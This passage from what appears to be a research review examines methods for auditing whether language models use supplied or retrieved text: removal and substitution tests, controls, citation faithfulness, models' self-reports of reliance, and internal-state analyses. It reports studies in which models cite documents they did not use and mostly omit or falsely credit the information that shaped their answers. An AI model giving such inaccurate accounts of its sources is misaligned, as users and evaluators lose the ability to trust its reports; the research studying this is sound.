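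Fasolino's study is mainly about edited passages, but it also compared unedited retrieval with no text at all (closed-book). Retrieval lowered the share of runs that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly from 83.7% to 77.6%. With retrieval, the model missed eight questions it had answered correctly closed-book, mostly because the search had not found the needed fact. For example, when asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers from memory but replied "Not enough information" when given passages.

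The six-point difference is only nine of 147 runs. The 37 distinct questions were about well-known subjects, and the model was small, with compressed weights. Retrieval would probably have helped with more obscure facts. The Kaepernick example also points to a problem with the comparison that a larger sample would not fix.

### The effect of an "answer only from the context" instruction

When Fasolino gave the model passages, he told it to answer only from them and otherwise to say that there was not enough information. The closed-book runs had no passages, so he told the model to use its own knowledge instead. As Fasolino acknowledges, this means the instructions changed along with the passages. The model may have been able to answer the question about Kaepernick in both runs, but withheld the answer in the run with passages because it was told to use only those.

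A third condition helps to separate the two changes. The model received passages that were true but irrelevant, with the same strict instruction.

| Passages | Instruction | Right | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant search results | Use only the context | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| True but irrelevant | Use only the context | 0% | 100% |
| None | Use your own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |

Comparing the first two rows suggests that every correct answer depended on the relevant passages, but comparing the first and third shows that most of the same answers would have been right without any passages. The first comparison tests what this system, with its instruction, would have done without useful text, while the second tests what the model could have answered from memory. Anyone who reports that answers "depended on the context" needs to say what replaced the context and what the model was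 told to do.

The strict instruction can also make an answer depend on a passage that doesn't contain it. If the passage mentions the right subject but lacks the answer, that mention might be enough to prompt the model to answer from memory, when it would have declined to answer if given an irrelevant passage.

The same problem affects the suppression rates. The system that Astaraki and colleagues tested had to base its final answer strictly on the retrieved passages. If the search failed and the model therefore declined to answer, the question would count as suppressed, just as if a misleading passage had changed its answer. Small differences between the runs are also easy to introduce. Zhou and colleagues asked the model to end its answer with a line naming the information it relied on, but left this request out of the repeat runs without the item.

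An auditor can test the text and the instruction separately. One pair of runs uses a permissive instruction, such as "use the passages if they help, and otherwise your own knowledge", with and without the text. A loss in that pair is much better evidence that the text misled the model. Another pair uses the strict instruction with relevant and then irrelevant passages, which shows how much the system relies on the search when it is told not to use its own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues point out that removing the text can change the task itself when the text is a tool's result in the middle of a longer task or part of a conversation.

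### Answers that stay the same

As the dog-park question showed, removing the supplied knowledge can't show whether a model used it when the model would have answered correctly without it, and repeating the test more times doesn't help. This limit affects a large share of correct answers. In the reconstructed PIQA counts, 75% of the answers that were correct with the text were also correct without it. The figure is 78% for Qwen3-8B with correct suggestions, and 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the chemistry questions, which Astaraki and colleagues chose partly because models did poorly on them closed-book. As models learn more in training, this share will tend to rise on any fixed test.

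Some of these answers show signs that the model used the knowledge it was given. In one case that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, the model did not recognise the phrase "Quality Vandal" in the question, and its written reasoning was consistent with the search result. Yet it gave the same answer in three of four runs without that result, so the result counted as not influential. If the written reasoning describes how the model reached its answer, which it may not, the model used the search result on that occasion but usually didn't need it.

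Two supplied passages can also each be enough to produce the answer. If both name the mayor of a town, removing either one leaves the other, so neither will seem to matter in a test that removes one passage at a time. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten passages can be removed in 1,023 ways, which at four repeats each comes to 4,092 runs for a single question. Finding all the passages that contain the fact and removing them together takes fewer runs.

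Gained answers have a related weakness, because the test removes all of the text and not just the needed fact. Astaraki and colleagues looked at questions that each model had failed closed-book. The models averaged 77.9% correct when their searches had touched on every linked fact, and 49.2% when at least one fact never turned up. The correct answers in the second group probably depended on something in the retrieved text, but the model must have supplied the missing link by memory, inference or luck.

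Auditing only questions that the model gets wrong closed-book, without the supplied text, avoids most overdetermined answers, which the model could have reached from either the text or its own memory. The results then apply only to unfamiliar facts, and a model may treat supplied text differently when it already has its own answer. One closed-book failure is also weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. In Zhou and colleagues' 500 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B gave mixed answers to 30, getting them right about half the time without any suggestion. A single closed-book run would have classed about half of those 30 as unknown.

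## Changing the knowledge to see whether the model ignores it

If removing the supplied text leaves an answer unchanged, an auditor can try a substitution test, which means changing the text to contradict the model's memory and checking which of the two the answer follows. For the dog-park question, the auditor could change the sentence about Jody to say that she wants to walk the dog. A model that uses the sentence would be more likely to choose walking, while a model that ignores it would still choose meeting other dog owners.

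### How the substitution test works

1. Find the fact in the supplied text that settles the answer.
2. Choose a false replacement of the same type, such as another person or another year. In a multiple-choice test, it has to point to one of the other options.
3. Change every mention of the fact, along with any detail that gives the original away, and leave everything else alone.
4. Ask the question again with the same instructions, several times.
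5. Record whether the answer follows the edit, stays with the original or becomes something else, such as a refusal.

A replacement of the same type can still be unbelievable. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) drew false answers at random from things of the right type. In one resulting sentence, John Farrow was the director of *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008, decades after his death. In another, an Assyrian king was the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Llama 4 Maverick kept its own answer in these cases, but that isn't evidence that it ignores the text it is given.

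Other details in the passage can also reveal the edit. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, and models kept their own answers about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support a false answer, and models adopted that answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to details in the 2021 passages that still fitted the original name. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models.

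*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses a stronger design, with two edited copies of each passage. The copies are identical except for one fact, where each has a different invented name, number or date. If the model answers with each copy's invented value, it must have got those values from the passages, since it could hardly have remembered or guessed both. The experiment loads each passage into a small set of extra weights instead of the model's input, but the same design works for text supplied in the input.

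Substitution can reveal reliance on the text that a removal test would miss. Without any supplied text, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 279 of Jeripity Venkata's 450 questions, which were mostly about films, books and other creative works. In one condition, he quoted the model's own answer back to it, added a false sentence and asked again. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer in 98.2% of those 279 cases. If the added sentences had been true, GPT-5.5 would still have answered correctly without them, so a removal test would have found no reliance on them.

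This still doesn't prove that the model used the text in the original run. Suppose the woman with two alarm clocks resets one from seven to six and wakes at six. That clock can evidently wake her, but the other one may have woken her the day before, when both rang at seven. Similarly, if a model's answer follows an edit, we can tell that the model reads the text and that the text can override its memory. The model probably also read the text when it agreed with the model's memory, but it may have answered from memory.

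### Random, irrelevant and reworded text

An answer may change for reasons unrelated to the edited fact, so the test needs controls. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) illustrate several in *The Intrusion Pathway*, using the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". The table shows how the model's raw score for "Berlin", before the model turns its scores into probabilities, changes when different text precedes the sentence.

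| Text placed first | Kind of text | Change in score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | Contains the answer | +4.8 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | False | −2.6 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | Same kind of fact, different country | +1.8 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | True but irrelevant | −2.3 |
| Calculator. | Random word | −0.2 |

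Replacing the passage with random text shows whether extra words affect the answer regardless of their meaning. Replacing it with true but irrelevant text shows whether any sensible prose would work as well. If the model gives the same correct answer with either replacement, it didn't need the facts in the passage.

However, irrelevant text can distract the model, so it is not a neutral control. In this example, the sentence about computers hurt the right answer almost as much as the false claim about Munich. If the model answers correctly with the real passage but incorrectly with an irrelevant one, the distraction may be the cause, so the auditor should also run the question with no text. Kukreja and colleagues tested five fairly small open models without chat training, and current chat systems may be harder to distract.

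The sentence about France raised the score for Berlin without mentioning Germany, probably because it showed what kind of answer was wanted.

A paraphrase keeps the fact and changes the wording. If the answer changes anyway, the model is sensitive to wording, so a change after a factual edit is weaker evidence that the fact mattered. Paraphrasing can easily change more than the wording by accident. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) presented the same false claims as casual posts, encyclopedia articles and formal documents such as scientific papers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was less likely to carry out tasks based on the claims when the documents were more formal. But the formal versions also had more detail, which may have given the model more grounds for refusing.

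### Scores that barely moved

Several older studies scrambled a system's knowledge and found that its scores hardly changed. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested systems that combined BERT with ConceptNet. They trained each system on the real database, froze the system, and then altered every link in the database. One method swapped the relations between links, so that "is located in" might become "is used for". Another deleted all but ten links. In a third, a program learned which relations it could replace with unlikely ones while keeping accuracy high.

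The table gives the accuracy of the stronger of their two systems on the science test OpenBookQA and on CommonsenseQA, whose questions were built from ConceptNet.

| Knowledge | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without ConceptNet | 62.0% | 53.4% |
| Real links | 68.0% | 57.2% |
| Relations swapped | 67.3% | 53.4% |
| All but ten links deleted | 67.6% | 51.0% |
| Relations replaced by the trained program | 67.7% | 55.5% |

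On OpenBookQA, the system kept nearly all of its advantage with almost no facts left, so the advantage must have come mostly from something else, perhaps the extra parts of the network or the training with ConceptNet. On CommonsenseQA, swapping the relations eliminated the advantage, so the system relied on the links. The trained program's changes preserved about half of the advantage, but the program had searched for changes that would preserve it. Raman and colleagues conclude that such systems don't use the database as a person would, which fits the OpenBookQA result better than the CommonsenseQA one.

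Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, ran a similar check on their own system, which led the public rankings for writing paragraph-length answers to questions from a Reddit forum. They replaced the retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs with random ones when the system answered. Its score for overlap with human answers fell from 24.42 to 24.20. They also show that this score is a poor measure of quality, so they asked people to compare the answers. People preferred the answers written with the real paragraphs in 40% of comparisons and those written with random paragraphs in 33%, and the rest were ties. When a setting made the wording more varied, people slightly preferred the answers written with random paragraphs.

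One reason was that at least 81% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the system's training data. The answers shared 52.3% of their words with the retrieved paragraphs when the system had read them and 51.2% when it had not, so shared words were not a reliable sign that the system had used the paragraphs.

*Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied systems that look up the people, places and terms in a text and add stored facts about them. It compared matched facts with randomly chosen ones on 12 datasets, making the swap in training as well as testing. Scores generally differed by no more than one point. When one system had to find medical terms in Chinese text, it scored 94.00 with matched facts, 93.89 with random facts and 93.79 with random numbers in place of facts, compared with 92.5 for plain BERT.

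These results show that the systems didn't need matched facts to reach their scores, but a system trained on matched facts may still use them. Fu and colleagues trained a separate system for each condition, and training on random facts would tend to teach a system to disregard them.

### What recent models do with altered facts

Recent models often follow an altered fact, but how often they do so depends heavily on the instructions. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models with true, conflicting and irrelevant passages in *CUB*, a benchmark for the use of supplied text. A model scores a point if it gives the answer in a true or conflicting passage, or if it keeps the answer it gave without any passage when shown an irrelevant one. The table shows results for single-sentence facts, such as a person's place of birth. The "selected prompt" is one of 12 that the researchers wrote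 or generated for the task.

| Model and prompt | True fact | Altered fact | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, default prompt | 99.3% | 25.7% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4.1, selected prompt | 100.0% | 95.6% | 94.0% |
| Command A, default prompt | 100.0% | 100.0% | 4.1% |
| Command A, selected prompt | 97.0% | 92.8% | 48.4% |

GPT-4.1 followed nearly every altered fact when the prompt included instructions. The default prompt gave only the fact and a sentence to complete, and an auditor who used it alone might have concluded that the model mostly ignores supplied text.

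Command A, which Cohere built for use with retrieved documents, followed every altered fact under the default prompt. But an irrelevant fact also made it abandon its own answer almost every time (third column), so its perfect score on altered facts isn't evidence that it followed them because they were relevant to the question.

Irrelevant passages also need checking before use. Hagström and colleagues took some of theirs from the same Wikipedia pages as the true passages. In 14% of these cases, at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after reading the supposedly irrelevant passage. Some of the passages may have contained the answer, and others hinted at it. For a question about the weapon the grim reaper carries, the passage was just the page heading "Scythe".

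The models that Jeripity Venkata tested in 2026 followed false sentences even more often. When the false sentence came alone before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, these rates fell to 85.1%, 84.0% and 96.0%. When the prompt warned that the text might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge, the rates fell to between 6% and 12% on a subset of 100 questions.

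Short sentences about films are an easy case, and the models hadn't known many of the answers beforehand. Luo and colleagues used harder questions from psychology, economics and health, and kept 86 that each of their five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, they had a language model write a document supporting the most plausible wrong option. Given these documents, the five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose the wrong option in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers more often than the others. Across these and two older sets of questions, only about a third of the answers mentioned any conflict. The psychology documents misled the models most, and the models objected to them least often.

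Counting changed answers misses text that shifts a model's preference without reversing it. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, measure the preference directly as

log P(original answer) − log P(altered answer).

They calculated this for 1,000 facts with no evidence, with supporting evidence, and with evidence edited to support a false value, such as 1889 instead of 1879 for Einstein's birth year. The example below uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms to show how the calculation works.

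| Evidence | P(1879) | P(1889) | Preference for 1879 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Supports 1879 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.5 |
| Supports 1889 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

The model's most likely answer is 1879 all three times, so neither a removal test nor an ordinary substitution test would find an effect, even though both texts clearly changed the difference between the two answers' scores. The measure is also partly protected against distraction, because text that lowers both scores equally leaves the difference unchanged.

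Ponkshe and colleagues compared ordinary models with small models that had practised searching from the start of their training and were given about the same amount of computing. Both kinds of evidence had a larger effect on the search-trained models. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their strongest models.

### Ignored, misread or not combined

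Substitution can also help explain wrong answers when the supplied text was sufficient. Suppose a text names a film's director and gives her birth year as 1971 and the lead actor's as 1964. Asked when the director was born, the model answers 1964. An auditor can look for the cause in three steps.

1. Change both years in the text and ask again. If the model still answers 1964, and also gives that answer without the text, it probably *ignored* the text.
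2. Otherwise, restore the text and ask about each fact separately: who directed the film, and when was the woman with that name born? If the model gets either one wrong, it *misread* the text.
3. If it gets both right but still fails the full question, it had the facts and did *not combine* them.

Changing only the actor's year also helps locate the mistake. If we change it to 1958 and the answer becomes 1958 too, the model took the year from the actor's line. This doesn't explain the mistake, since the model may have misread the line or lost track of whose birthday it was looking for. The separate questions help to tell these apart, though they also spell out steps the model would otherwise have to work out itself.

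*ConFiQA*, a test whose texts contain deliberately false facts, gives some indication of how common each kind of error is, though no study here measures this. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports how often two small models gave exactly the answer the text supports.

| Model and prompt | One step | Several steps, one false fact | Several steps, several false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary prompt | 49.0% | 41.3% | 22.5% |
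| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt to follow the text | 67.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary prompt | 64.2% | 55.1% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt to follow the text | 69.2% | 59.5% | 61.1% |

The second prompt raised Llama's score from 22.5% to 57.3% with the same questions and texts, so in many of the earlier failures the model had probably ignored or rejected the false facts rather than failed to combine them. With the second prompt, both models still did 8 to 13 points worse on questions with several steps. That gap may reflect trouble combining facts, although each extra step is also another chance to misread something.

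Extra text can also cause errors. In the same study, adding passages that resembled the question but were irrelevant to it cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 71% to 59%, even though the needed text was still there. An auditor can therefore repeat a failed question with only the needed passages, as in the isolated-evidence condition of Xia's protocol. If the model then answers correctly, it could read and combine the facts without the other passages present.

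### Whether a false passage is a fair test

When a true passage agrees with what the model learned in training, the model has no grounds to discount it. Replacing it with a false passage creates a conflict. If an auditor changes the capital of Germany to Munich, for example, a good model should discount the claim, so an answer that doesn't follow the edit may mean that the model processed the passage and rejected the claim, rather than ignored the passage.

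There is evidence that models sometimes read an altered passage, reject it and keep their original answer. When Hagström and colleagues asked models whether a passage was relevant, some replied that it was irrelevant because the altered fact was wrong, although they had been told to set their own knowledge aside. Those models had obviously read the passage. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, all five models were much more likely to keep the right answer when they had pointed out the conflict. An auditor who labelled every unchanged answer "ignored" would mislabel many of these cases.

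The objection is much weaker when the answer follows the edit. A false statement is less likely to influence the model than a true one, so if the edited statement changes the answer, the original would probably have influenced it too. The main exception is that the model may attend more to a surprising claim than to a familiar one, in which case the test would overstate how much the model normally relies on the text.

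Auditors can also make the conflict less obvious by using more plausible false documents. Luo and colleagues had the models rate how plausible each false document was. In realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. They occasionally flagged documents based on the correct answer too, so an auditor should include some unedited texts to measure how often a model flags them by mistake.

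Passages about invented subjects don't conflict with the model's memory. *Encode Once, Answer Many* includes passages about fictional people and places, with questions that the model can answer only at chance level without them. These passages test whether a model can take a new fact from a text, but not how it uses a text when its memory already contains the answer. Real passages that happen to favour a wrong answer still conflict with the model's memory, just as edited passages do.

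Changing the instructions is more useful when the answer stays the same. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, models mostly rejected a false sentence when told to use their own knowledge, but the same models followed it almost every time when told to use only the document. An auditor can therefore repeat the edited question and tell the model to use only the document. If the model now gives the altered answer, it was able to read the fact and may have relied on its memory instead the first time. If it still gives the original answer, it is much more likely to be ignoring the text.

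## What citations, self-reports and internal signals reveal

Removal and substitution tests need several extra runs for each answer. Finding the evidence in the original run would take much less computation. An evaluator could look at the source the model cited, ask the model where its answer came from, or examine the numbers inside the network.

### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. A *faithful* citation must also point to a document that the model received and that causally affected the statement. Most evaluations check only for support, usually with an entailment model.

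The causal condition could mean either dependence or use. Suppose a model reads in a document that Berlin is the capital of Germany, but would have answered "Berlin" anyway. Its citation is faithful if the condition means use and unfaithful if it means dependence. Under either meaning, the definition rules out systems that write an answer first and then look for documents to cite, since those documents can't have affected the answer.

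In 2024, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model built to answer with citations. They gave it questions from real users, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked again. The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when that document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

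The researchers assume that a model which cites a document just for containing the phrase must be post-rationalising, and so conclude that post-rationalisation is common. They also describe the result as showing that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. But 57% is how often the model cited a document that they had altered to attract a citation. The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be very different.

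The assumption itself is also doubtful, as a later example shows. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article was still there.

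The new citation is clearly bad, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model could have taken Ledger's name from the article and then attached the wrong number. Khan and Bhuyan also note that the added words are in the plot summary, so a model told to answer from the passages might cite them just to follow that instruction. In this case the summary mentions the Joker just before the added words, and a generous reader could complete the sentence. Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked by hand how often this explanation applies.

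Their prompt also required the model to give exactly one citation for every sentence or else reply "I don't know", so the model could not indicate that an answer came from memory.

A citation can also stay the same when the model didn't use the document. The model could answer from memory and then cite whichever passage matches best, which will often be the original rather than one with a few stray words at the end. The share of citations that move could therefore be higher or lower than the share that are unfaithful.

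Khan and Bhuyan did fix another weakness of the original test, which lacked a control condition in which the words were not added. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, the question set Wallat and colleagues used.

| Document altered | What counts as a citation | With the added words | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | For the same statement | 52 of 371 (14%) | 0 of 371 |
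| From a different question | For the same statement | 40 of 371 (11%) | 0 of 371 |
| Already cited for another statement | Anywhere in the answer | 58 of 69 (84%) | 69 of 69 (100%) |
| Already cited for another statement | For the same statement | 9 of 69 (13%) | 0 of 69 |

The 84% in the third row is weaker evidence of bad citations than it looks, because the model had cited all of those documents before anyone altered them. Wallat and colleagues say they looked for citations of the same phrase, so their 55% may not have this problem.

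For retrieved but uncited documents, the rate was 9% to 15% on three sets of questions about Wikipedia and 3% on a set that used other web pages. All are far below 57%, but the two studies differ in the model, the length of the added text and the rules for counting. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model by a detectable amount, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. This is unsurprising, since the rewards didn't depend on the citations.

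Looking inside a model gives some further evidence that citing and answering can be separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what determines whether Llama 3.1 8B adds a citation. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other, and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket after its answer.

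When the document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect on the citation, although the question was worded identically in both runs. The state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. The researchers conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names between the question and the document, and that this matching may run alongside the process that produces the answer. When they strengthened the parts of the network involved in citing by 20%, over 90% of missing citations were restored and the answers hardly changed.

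Van Dort and Heuss tested only one small model, with one document at a time, and did not trace how it produced its answers. Matching names would also be a sensible first step for a model that then uses the document, so a citation that starts this way could still be faithful.

### Asking the model what it relied on

Zhou and colleagues gave models prompts that each contained a question and a user's tentative suggestion. They told the model to end its response with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none". They then compared this line with the result of their removal test, which counts a suggestion as influential if the model adopts it but rarely gives the same answer without it.

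A model can make two kinds of error here. An *omission* leaves out a suggestion that was influential, and a *false attribution* credits one that wasn't. The score is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited).

A model that always answers "none" or always credits the user scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. The table shows six of them, along with the small open model Qwen3-8B before and after training on this task.

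| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when not influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

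Most of the models usually did not mention a suggestion that had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini mentioned most of them, but it credited the user almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference.

Even the best score in the group is less useful than it sounds, because suggestions rarely influenced these models. Each question was asked once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one, giving about 3,400 answers, and the suggestion influenced GPT-5.5 in only 270 of them. GPT-5.5 credited the suggestion in about 150 of those answers, but also in about 700 where it had made no difference. Its reports of relying on the user were therefore right only about one time in six. Its reports of "none" were right about 95% of the time, but always reporting "none" would have been right 92% of the time.

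Some of the false attributions may be honest reports of use. If a model considers the suggestion, finds that it agrees with memory and credits the user, the removal test counts the credit as false because the answer didn't depend on the suggestion. Zhou and colleagues told two untrained open models to name only information that had changed the answer. One barely improved and the other got worse, so misunderstanding the instruction is probably not the main problem, at least for those models.

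Training helped much more. The researchers took a model's own responses, replaced only the last line of each with the removal test's result, and trained the model on the corrected responses. On a separate set of 105 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86. When they shuffled the corrected lines among the responses before training, it scored 0.50, so the model wasn't just learning to write a plausible last line. Another version learned to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning. Its reasoning scored 0.74, but its final line still scored 0.50.

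The 0.86 should be compared with the score of a simple rule that attributes an answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree. That rule would score between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model and the questions, because models seldom give the same wrong answer as the user unless the user influenced them. The rule is no better than chance on answers that agree with the suggestion. On these harder cases, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77, which is better evidence than the 0.86 that the model had learned something about dependence.

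### From user suggestions to retrieved passages

Zhou and colleagues did not test the frontier models on retrieved passages. Their other results suggest that the rates for user suggestions would poorly predict the rates for passages. On the 105 trivia questions, untrained Qwen3-8B never credited a user suggestion that influenced its answer. When the same information came from a search tool, the model credited it in 94% of the cases where it influenced the answer, but also in 49% of the cases where it did not. Its errors in crediting search results were mostly false attributions rather than omissions.

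One frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, credited only 8% of the user suggestions that influenced its answers. When the answer instead appeared in an "answer key" in the developer's instructions, the model credited 92% of the keys that influenced its answers and none of those that didn't. When a more neutral note in the same place gave the answer, the model credited nearly every note, whether or not it had influenced the answer.

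The test closest to ordinary retrieval paired science questions with passages that a language model had written to argue for a wrong answer. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 0.66 and tended to credit passages that had made no difference. Training on several kinds of supplied information, including passages, raised the score to between 0.77 and 0.84, but training on user suggestions alone lowered it. A second test used retrieved documents that contained misinformation, but the documents influenced too few answers to allow a measurement.

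### Where a source report comes from

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) examines how a model produces its report. The method relies on the *key-value cache*, where a model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each piece of text it reads or writes. The model uses these numbers when it processes later text. The numbers for each piece also depend on the text before it, so the same question can leave different numbers in the cache when it follows different documents.

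In one experiment, researchers gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?". After each model answered, they edited its cache, then asked it whether the answer came from the document ("context") or its own knowledge ("knowledge").

In one experiment, researchers removed the document's part of the cache or replaced it with another document's. The models' reports of where their answers came from never changed, even though the models could quote the replacement when asked. For example, a model that had read that Tokyo was the capital and answered "Tokyo" still reported "context" as its source after the sentence about Tokyo was removed.

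In another experiment, the researchers left the document alone and replaced the part of the cache for the question and answer with the same part from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document. This time the model's report always changed to match the other run. For example, a model might answer "Paris" after reading an irrelevant sentence about snow. Given the stored question and answer from a run with "The capital of France is Paris", it would report "context".

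The reports therefore depended on something left over from the process of answering, rather than on rereading the document or checking the answer against memory alone. Afendulev and colleagues stress that they cannot tell whether this leftover state records that the document *contained* the answer or that the model *used* it, so the reports may not be trustworthy.

In the Paris example, the models could name the capital without the document, so either their memory or the true sentence in the document was enough to produce the answer. A model that noticed the sentence but answered from memory might have the same internal state as one that took the answer from the sentence, and might also report "context".

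In another experiment, Afendulev and colleagues calculated the average difference between the stored values after relevant and irrelevant documents, then added or subtracted it while two of the models were answering. When the document gave a false answer, this switched 51% to 85% of answers from the document's version to the remembered one, or the reverse, against the model's instructions. Random changes of the same size usually switched no more than about 4%, but 24% in one case. So the state that affects the report can also affect which source the model answers from, but the experiment doesn't show which source a model used when both agreed.

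The study also included only runs in which the model had first given the expected answer and the expected report. That makes sense for finding out what changes a report, but it means an auditor can't learn from the results how often such reports are right.

### Learned weights and attention

Some systems assign a weight to each piece of supplied knowledge, and these weights appear to show directly what the model used. In Mitra and colleagues' best system, BERT or RoBERTa converted each of the ten retrieved sentences, combined with the question and one answer option, into a list of numbers. A further layer gave each list a weight, with the ten weights adding up to 1, and the system scored the option from the weighted sum of the lists.

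The researchers plotted the weight given to each sentence against the share of words it had in common with the question and option. Some sentences with little overlap had high weights, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model could recognise useful knowledge. They also found that RoBERTa gave somewhat higher weights than BERT to sentences with 20% to 30% overlap, and they attributed RoBERTa's better answers to this.

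Their scores make that explanation doubtful. The plots are for PIQA, where retrieved text lowered RoBERTa's test accuracy from 79.4% to 78.2%. On PIQA's validation questions, a version of the BERT system that gave every sentence equal weight scored 76.76%, and the version with learned weights scored 76.82%, a difference of about one question in 1,838.

The weights are hard to interpret. They must add up to 1, so some sentences get substantial weight even if all ten are useless. Each list of numbers represents the question and the option as well as the sentence, so a high weight may reflect the question or the option instead. To find out whether a highly weighted sentence mattered, an auditor still has to remove it and check whether the answer changes.

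Attention weights raise similar problems. They determine how much each word draws on each earlier word. An answer's total attention to a passage doesn't show what information the answer took from it or whether the rest of the network used that information. An answer could also draw on the document indirectly, by attending to the question, because the cache experiments show that the stored question contains some information from the document.

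*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* trained models to pay more attention to supplied facts that contradict their memory. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions with several false facts rose from 22.5% to 87.7%. But the method also removed irrelevant facts, marked the contradictory ones and trained the model on the task, so the change in attention may account for only part of the gain.

The method used a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input, to find the contradictory facts. An auditor can use the probe to detect that a fact conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, but not to determine whether the model's answer followed that fact. When an answer is overdetermined, there is no conflict to detect.

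### Estimating the effect of each sentence

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each part of the supplied text contributed to an answer by removing many random combinations of parts. The paper distinguishes this from finding text that *supports* the answer. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, the text may contain no support for that answer, but the method should still identify the misread sentence.

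The method has five steps.

1. Split the supplied text into parts, usually sentences.
2. Make a shortened copy in which each sentence has an even chance of staying or going.
3. Calculate the probability p that the model would give its original answer from this copy, and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Repeat with other random copies. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a text of 98 sentences.
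5. Fit a formula that predicts the log-odds by adding up a score for each sentence that stayed. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, pushes small scores to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

This helps when, to take an invented example, passages A and B both name a town's mayor and the model doesn't already know the name. Removing one passage at a time can't detect the model's reliance on them, because the other passage still supplies the name.

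| Passages kept | Probability of the original answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| A only | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| B only | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 |

In the fitted formula, each passage's score is the average log-odds with the passage minus the average without it. The average is 2.94 with A and 0 without A (the average of 2.94 and −2.94). A and B therefore both score 2.94, or slightly less with LASSO. The formula fits imperfectly because it predicts that two passages will have twice the effect of one, but it shows that both matter.

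If the model already knows the mayor's name, however, the probability might be 0.95 in all four rows, and both scores would be zero. The method works when two passages each contain the answer, but not when the answer is in both a passage and the model's memory.

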